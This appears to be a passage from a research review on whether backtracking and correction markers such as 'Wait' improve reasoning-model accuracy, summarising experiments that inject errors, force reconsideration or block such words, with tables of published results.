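A better predictor was the share of steps that belonged to abandoned approaches. A higher share went with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and kept the one with the lowest share, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by up to 10%. Choosing among finished traces shows only that the share predicts accuracy, although they present the result as causal evidence. Their test of editing the traces is stronger. Removing abandoned approaches from incorrect traces raised accuracy, which suggests that a failed attempt still influences the model after it has backtracked.

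The same confound affects simpler measures, such as answer length, in stronger models. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that models of all sizes and from several developers tended to write more tokens on questions they got wrong. This does not show that shorter answers would have been right.

### Forced reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also made models reconsider. After a model had answered, they queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, this raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.4 points. The gain came from a second pass, so it doesn't measure what a reversal achieves within one generation.

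The net-gain formula explains why the same cue helped some models and hurt another. The two middle columns below follow from the published counts.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 |

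The 1.5B model was almost as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to fix a wrong answer. Its accuracy still rose because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong, which gave it more answers to fix than to spoil. At the same rates, a model with more than about half of its first answers right would have become less accurate. Only the 7B model was clearly more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

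In its second pass, the 1.5B model changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These numbers would have been about equal if the second pass had been a fresh attempt of the same quality, so trying again doesn't fully explain the gain. But the second pass also had its own token allowance, which may have helped a model that had only 750 tokens the first time.

In a larger set of results for the same model, a second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of answers and by 5.8 points on the rest. Only 19.7% of the uncertain answers were right at first, so there were fewer correct answers to spoil by reconsidering them. Uncertainty is therefore a useful guide to when a second pass is worthwhile, even though spontaneous changes of strategy didn't help when the model was uncertain.

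### What changes after the first answer

Researchers can avoid comparing different attempts by tracking the answers within a single trace. Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct answers in about 9,400 traces from their three reasoning models.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Times proposed, on average | Traces with three or more answers | Proposals in those traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
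| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 3.8% | 26.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 2.7% | 23.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 3.1% | 16.7 |

Most backtracking after an answer is therefore rechecking, and it can't have changed the accuracy of the 84% to 89% of traces with a single answer. Only the remaining 11% to 16% could contain a wrong answer that was corrected or a correct answer that was changed to a wrong one.

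In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used a language model to find every candidate answer, and also checked whether each one was right. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next either repeated the earlier answer or went from one right answer to another. Passages that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total.

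The table shows average accuracy over the five tests. The last column is based on average token counts.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% |
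| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% |
| R1-0528 (685B) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% |

All eight models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first ones, so they corrected more wrong answers than they replaced right ones with wrong ones. A small gain in accuracy can also remove a large share of the remaining errors. On MATH-500, R1-0528's error rate fell from 4.8% for first answers to 1.6% for final ones, a reduction of two-thirds. On the harder AIME problems, its error rate fell by only 0.4 points for the 2024 set and 0.4 points for the 2025 set.

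Some of these fixes may not be real. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the candidate answers the language model extracted, and a misread first answer looks like an error that the reasoning model later corrected. AIME answers are always whole numbers, which are easy to extract, and this could be one reason the gains there are so small. But when Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. That drop is close to the 3.5-point gain in the table, which suggests that most of the gain is real.

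They also found that training raised accuracy mostly by improving the models' first answers. Fine-tuning two chat models on traces cut off after the sixth candidate answer, instead of the first, raised accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. In two other models, reinforcement learning improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while corrections added 0.3 and 0.1. Choosing training traces that contained a successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves. Their chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed at around 4% to 6%, whether none or all of the problems came with such a trace.

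The "first try" in the title can be very long. On AIME 2024, R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first answer, and any correction it made in that stretch counts towards the accuracy of the first answer. These figures therefore show that models gain little by reconsidering a complete answer, but not how much they gain by backtracking before they reach one.

A model that keeps repeating a wrong answer is also unlikely to correct it. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) interrupted traces at regular points to ask for the current answer, then ran four short continuations from each point. When a wrong answer matched all of the recent answers, Qwen3 recovered in 10.3% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5.4%. When it matched fewer than half of them, the rates were 31.3% and 27.9%. Repeating an answer is therefore a poor sign that the model has checked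 it, although the most stable errors may come from the hardest problems.

Recovery remains difficult for much newer models, at least in longer tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which use software tools over many steps, can recover from an error partway through a task. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan. Agents sometimes corrected the error without completing the recovery, so the two skills are separate. An agent may have to undo real effects of its mistake, so these rates don't apply to a single written answer.

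### Early repairs and late clusters

When a model backtracks is more informative about its accuracy than whether it backtracks. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Qwen3-8B generated traces for 60 AIME problems and then, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line backtracked. Two backtracks belong to the same cluster if they start within 500 words of each other. The table uses the paper's thresholds for moderate backtracking.

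| Measure | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with any backtracking | 93–96% | over 99% | 94–96% | over 99% |
| Median words before the first backtrack | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| Clusters per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Backtracking lines in the last twentieth | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

Nearly all traces backtrack, including those that reach the right answer, so an isolated backtrack doesn't indicate failure. The paper emphasises that the first backtrack comes earlier in correct traces, but wrong traces are about two and a half times as long. The first backtrack comes roughly a fifth of the way through wrong traces, compared with about a third of the way through correct ones. Length could also explain most of the difference in the number of clusters.

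The bottom row is better evidence because it compares traces at the same relative point. By the end, the model has mostly stopped revising right traces but is still revising wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters in 11 other combinations of model and test, including Qwen3.5-9B on AIME 2024, where it solved 93.3% of the problems.

Late clusters of backtracking don't necessarily cause wrong answers. A model that has found the right answer can check it, find no conflict and stop, while one with a wrong answer may keep finding conflicts that it can't resolve. Late backtracking would then be a sign that the model detected an error but failed to fix it. The pooled comparison also includes more wrong traces from hard problems.

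The pattern does little to predict wrong answers until late in a trace. The paper tested a filter that flags traces based on their backtracking so far. After 2,000 words, it flagged 21.7% of the AIME 2024 traces, but removing them raised accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.5%. After 5,000 words, accuracy among the remaining traces was only 68.2%, because the filter had discarded too many correct ones. After 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than that gave 80.6%.

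### What a correlation can establish

A correlation between backtracking and wrong answers can justify distrusting a trace in which the model is still backtracking near the end. It doesn't justify training the model to backtrack less, because the model may be responding to errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Researchers can control statistically only for causes they can measure, and their data usually don't include the most important one, which is whether the attempt had already gone wrong before the model backtracked.

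Counts of first and final answers come closer to measuring the effect of backtracking, since they follow one attempt over time. But they can't show whether a model that fixed its answer needed an explicit reversal or would have reached the same result by continuing to work. Testing that requires continuing the same partial answer both with and without the reversal.

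## Experiments that inject errors, force revision or suppress it

Models usually recover from an inserted error on an easy problem without explicitly backtracking, and blocking words such as "Wait" only slightly lowers large reasoning models' accuracy in mathematics. Making a model reconsider its answer also improves accuracy little. Because researchers change the text or restrict the next word in these experiments, they can more easily tell whether backtracking is harmful or the problem is just hard than they can from ordinary traces. But a model may still correct an error without using the blocked word.

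### One altered step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu altered one step of a correct solution by Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows the results on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Test | Normal accuracy | Silent recovery | Explicit correction | Wrong answer |
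|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between the two kinds of recovery depends on the judge prompt, as described earlier, and the true share of explicit corrections is probably lower. The 40.9% is probably too high, because the scoring software misread some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations, human readers found wrong answers in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. They found wrong answers in 15% of those from MMLU and none from GSM8K, so the three tests still rank in the same order.

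Recovery on GSM8K is mostly silent because the model doesn't need the altered step. If a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the altered step changes the 3 to a 7, the model can still get the 3 from the question. It writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7. On MMLU, the inserted errors are false claims in favor of a wrong option or against the right one. The model normally discusses the options in writing, so it is more likely to reject the false claim explicitly. BIG-Bench Hard tasks differ in a similar way. The judge found explicit corrections in 66.3% of continuations on a sarcasm task but in none on arithmetic, counting or true-false logic.

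### Difficulty and the type of error

The comparison between tests is flawed because the errors in GSM8K were altered numbers or operators, while those in the other tests were false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types of error on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
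|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Altered numbers led to wrong answers 16 times as often on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. However, about 86% of the errors in those continuations were verbal, and the overall result doesn't show the 46-point difference that the type of error made on hard arithmetic. On counting and true-false logic, altered numbers did slightly less harm than verbal errors. An error therefore seems to do the most damage when it enters a calculation that the model can't easily redo.

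Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the question format and types of error stayed the same. Across 29 subjects, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Difficulty here is relative to the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker than Gemma on all three tests, followed the error more often on each.

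The distilled reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave wrong answers in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although its normal accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking acquired through reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek trained its distilled models by imitation, and the experimenters altered only the written solution that follows the reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it without detecting the error.

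### Why steering mostly failed

A linear probe could partly predict from Gemma's activations whether an error would lead to a wrong answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Jia and Mu then steered the model along such a probe's direction at 11 strengths. In cases where the model normally recovered silently, none of the 726 steered continuations reached a wrong answer. In cases where the error normally carried through, 682 of 726 were still wrong. Steering along random directions gave about the same results.

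Steering along eight directions at once did slightly better. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. There were too few explicit corrections to tell whether steering affects them.

These failures don't contradict the experiments in which confidence vectors made models write "Wait" more or less often. Those vectors changed word choice, while Jia and Mu tried to change whether the model solved the problem. Their probe may detect that a calculation is too hard for the model, in which case removing that signal wouldn't enable the model to do the calculation.

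### Unhelpful thoughts in the trace

Reasoning models recover much less well when the inserted text is a longer passage of reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started the traces of R1-Distill models with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
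- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question.

When asked directly, most of the models could identify every kind of unhelpful text except wrong solutions. But every kind lowered accuracy when it was part of the model's own trace, in the worst case by 92% of the original score, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%. Larger models did worse than smaller ones with short passages about an unrelated question, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest on these.

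Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model on these short passages. In 16 of the successes, the model wrote in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. But 29 of the failures contained at least one "aha moment" in which the model rechecked a detail of the irrelevant problem without identifying the whole problem as irrelevant. So an "aha moment" in the trace doesn't show that the model has checked its reasoning against the question.

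Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or a full-length text about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Instructing them to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

These passages came from other traces, and many were long and ended in a final answer, so the test is harsher than changing one number. Their wording may also make recovery harder. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own reasoning in seven ways and found that changes in style, like errors, can impair recovery. This is consistent with QwQ's earlier difficulty with openings in another model's style.

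### False alarms

An injection test can also measure how often a model backtracks when nothing is wrong. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models two copies of a partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and checked whether a correction marker appeared within two sentences. They combined the hit rate $H$, after errors, and the false-alarm rate $F$, after correct steps, into two measures:

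$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means markers distinguish errors from correct steps better, and a lower $c$ means the model writes them more readily after both. Suppose training raises the hit rate from 60% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. Then $d'$ rises from 1.1 to 1.3 and $c$ falls from 0.3 to −0.4. The markers are more informative, but the model also writes them twice as often after correct steps.

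Kou and colleagues found that after OLMo-3's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, the model responded to errors more selectively but also became quicker to write "Wait" when there was no error. The first change supports the error-detection explanation, and the second supports the stylistic one.

### Making the model continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known way of forcing a model to reconsider. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the token that ends it and added "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the added "Wait" and found three.

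Forcing the model to continue reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two correct answers out of 30. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The researchers also compared different words, forcing the model to continue twice in each case.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
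|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word lowered accuracy on two of the tests, so extra length alone doesn't explain the benefit of "Wait". But the benefit was small. Adding "Wait" twice instead of letting the model stop gained one problem on AIME, about four on GPQA and none on MATH-500.

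Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, re-examined s1's AIME answers. Adding "Wait" left most of them unchanged, and after the fourth "Wait," accuracy fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Wu also found that most of the apparent relationship between length and accuracy came from cutting traces short, which leaves problems unfinished.

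Wu tested four other models by adding "Wait" to the finished answer and sending the whole conversation back. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8% after both the first and the second. The chat model Qwen2.5-72B changed 30% of its answers after the first "Wait", and its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 18.9% after the second. A reasoning model may gain less because it has already checked its answer several times before it finishes.

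### Blocking the words

The opposite experiment prevents a model from writing correction markers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made 17 words and their variants almost impossible to generate. These words included "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check" and "verify". The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five runs.

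| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Each AIME score comes from 150 answers to 30 problems. If those answers were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points. The scoring also favoured shorter traces, because a trace that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing counted as wrong.

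Other models lost more. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test, and its traces became 60% shorter. The smaller, distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the familiar structure of a trace. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten traces, likewise argues that blocking all reflection words can disrupt reasoning.

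*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), however, made eight words such as "wait" less likely in another distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with minimal loss of accuracy at every level of difficulty tested. The model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. The paper also found that inserting one "wait" could make the word 100 times as probable over the next 20 positions, so some later uses may follow from an earlier "wait" rather than from new errors.

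Blocking any common word can disturb a model, so a fair test needs a control. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a longer list of words in two distilled models, and separately blocked other, equally common words. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt.

| Model and test | Nothing blocked | Markers blocked | Equally common words blocked |
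|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking markers lowered accuracy in three of the eight rows, but in each of those rows blocking other words lowered it at least as much, so the losses don't necessarily come from missing corrections. The same may be true of the losses in the distilled Qwen3 models, because Wang and colleagues did not run this control and their list included ordinary words such as "any", "other" and "now".

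The gains are also hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens. In the other study, QwQ averaged more than 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem. With a limit this tight, a model can improve just by reaching an answer sooner.

### How real corrections can survive

Blocking words like "Wait" can leave a model's accuracy unchanged even if many of the corrections that followed them were real. Suppose that, in 1,000 problems, a model would normally write "Wait" and fix 30 wrong answers. With the word blocked, it still fixes 20 of them, either silently or in other words. It loses the other 10, but it also keeps 4 right answers that it would have abandoned and correctly finishes 6 solutions that would have run out of tokens, so its accuracy doesn't change.

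Yu and colleagues found that models went on verifying and revising when marker words were blocked, though the block list still allowed "But" and "However". In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B repeated essentially the same algebra five times when no words were blocked. With the words blocked, it still rejected a false root and checked its solution, but did each only once. Jia and Mu's results on GSM8K show that a model can also recover from an error without mentioning it.

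Many uses of "Wait" also come after the model has settled on its answer, according to *Oops, Wait*, so blocking them should rarely change the result. *Backtracking is Decorative* removed an internal signal instead of words and found no loss of accuracy.

Some models do well while rarely using the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 cases the word remained almost absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B reached 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other common openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace it. These models might still check their work in plainer language or make fewer mistakes, so the result shows only that high accuracy doesn't require these phrases.

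### One long search or several attempts

Even when backtracking helps, it uses computation that could go to several independent attempts instead. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from records of a search program, including its dead ends, while the direct model learned only from correct solutions. The direct model sampled several answers to each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right.

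A long trace costs more than several short ones with the same total length, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. For a model with $L$ layers and width $d$, the cost of writing $T$ tokens is:

$$L\left(kT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the fixed amount of compute per token in each layer. For the 17-million-parameter Countdown model, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 40% more compute than eight traces of 512 tokens.

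With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the depth of the search. Their Countdown puzzles take only three operations, so starting again takes little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, so starting again discards much more correct work. When the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles, the direct model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells reduced the larger backtracking model's advantage, though the results for a smaller model were inconclusive.

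The training traces also limited the backtracking model's performance. The search program solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudokus. The backtracking model copied the program's inefficient search on Countdown, and making the model larger didn't help. It also learned to write out steps that it could have done internally. After training on traces that skipped one step, it solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102, which brought it close to the direct model.

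The comparison favours independent attempts when a right answer is easy to recognise, as it is in both games. When the researchers instead took the direct model's most common answer on Countdown, the model did little better than with a single attempt. *s1* reports the opposite ranking on mathematics, where voting among 64 answers from the original chat model couldn't match s1-32B. But s1-32B had also learned from reasoning traces, so that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of one long attempt.

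Reinforcement learning with GRPO changed the result on Countdown. The backtracking model now solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, well above the search program's 57%, and its search no longer resembled the program's. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, but its answers became less varied, so further attempts helped less. Inefficient backtracking can therefore be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning, as it was for Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment.
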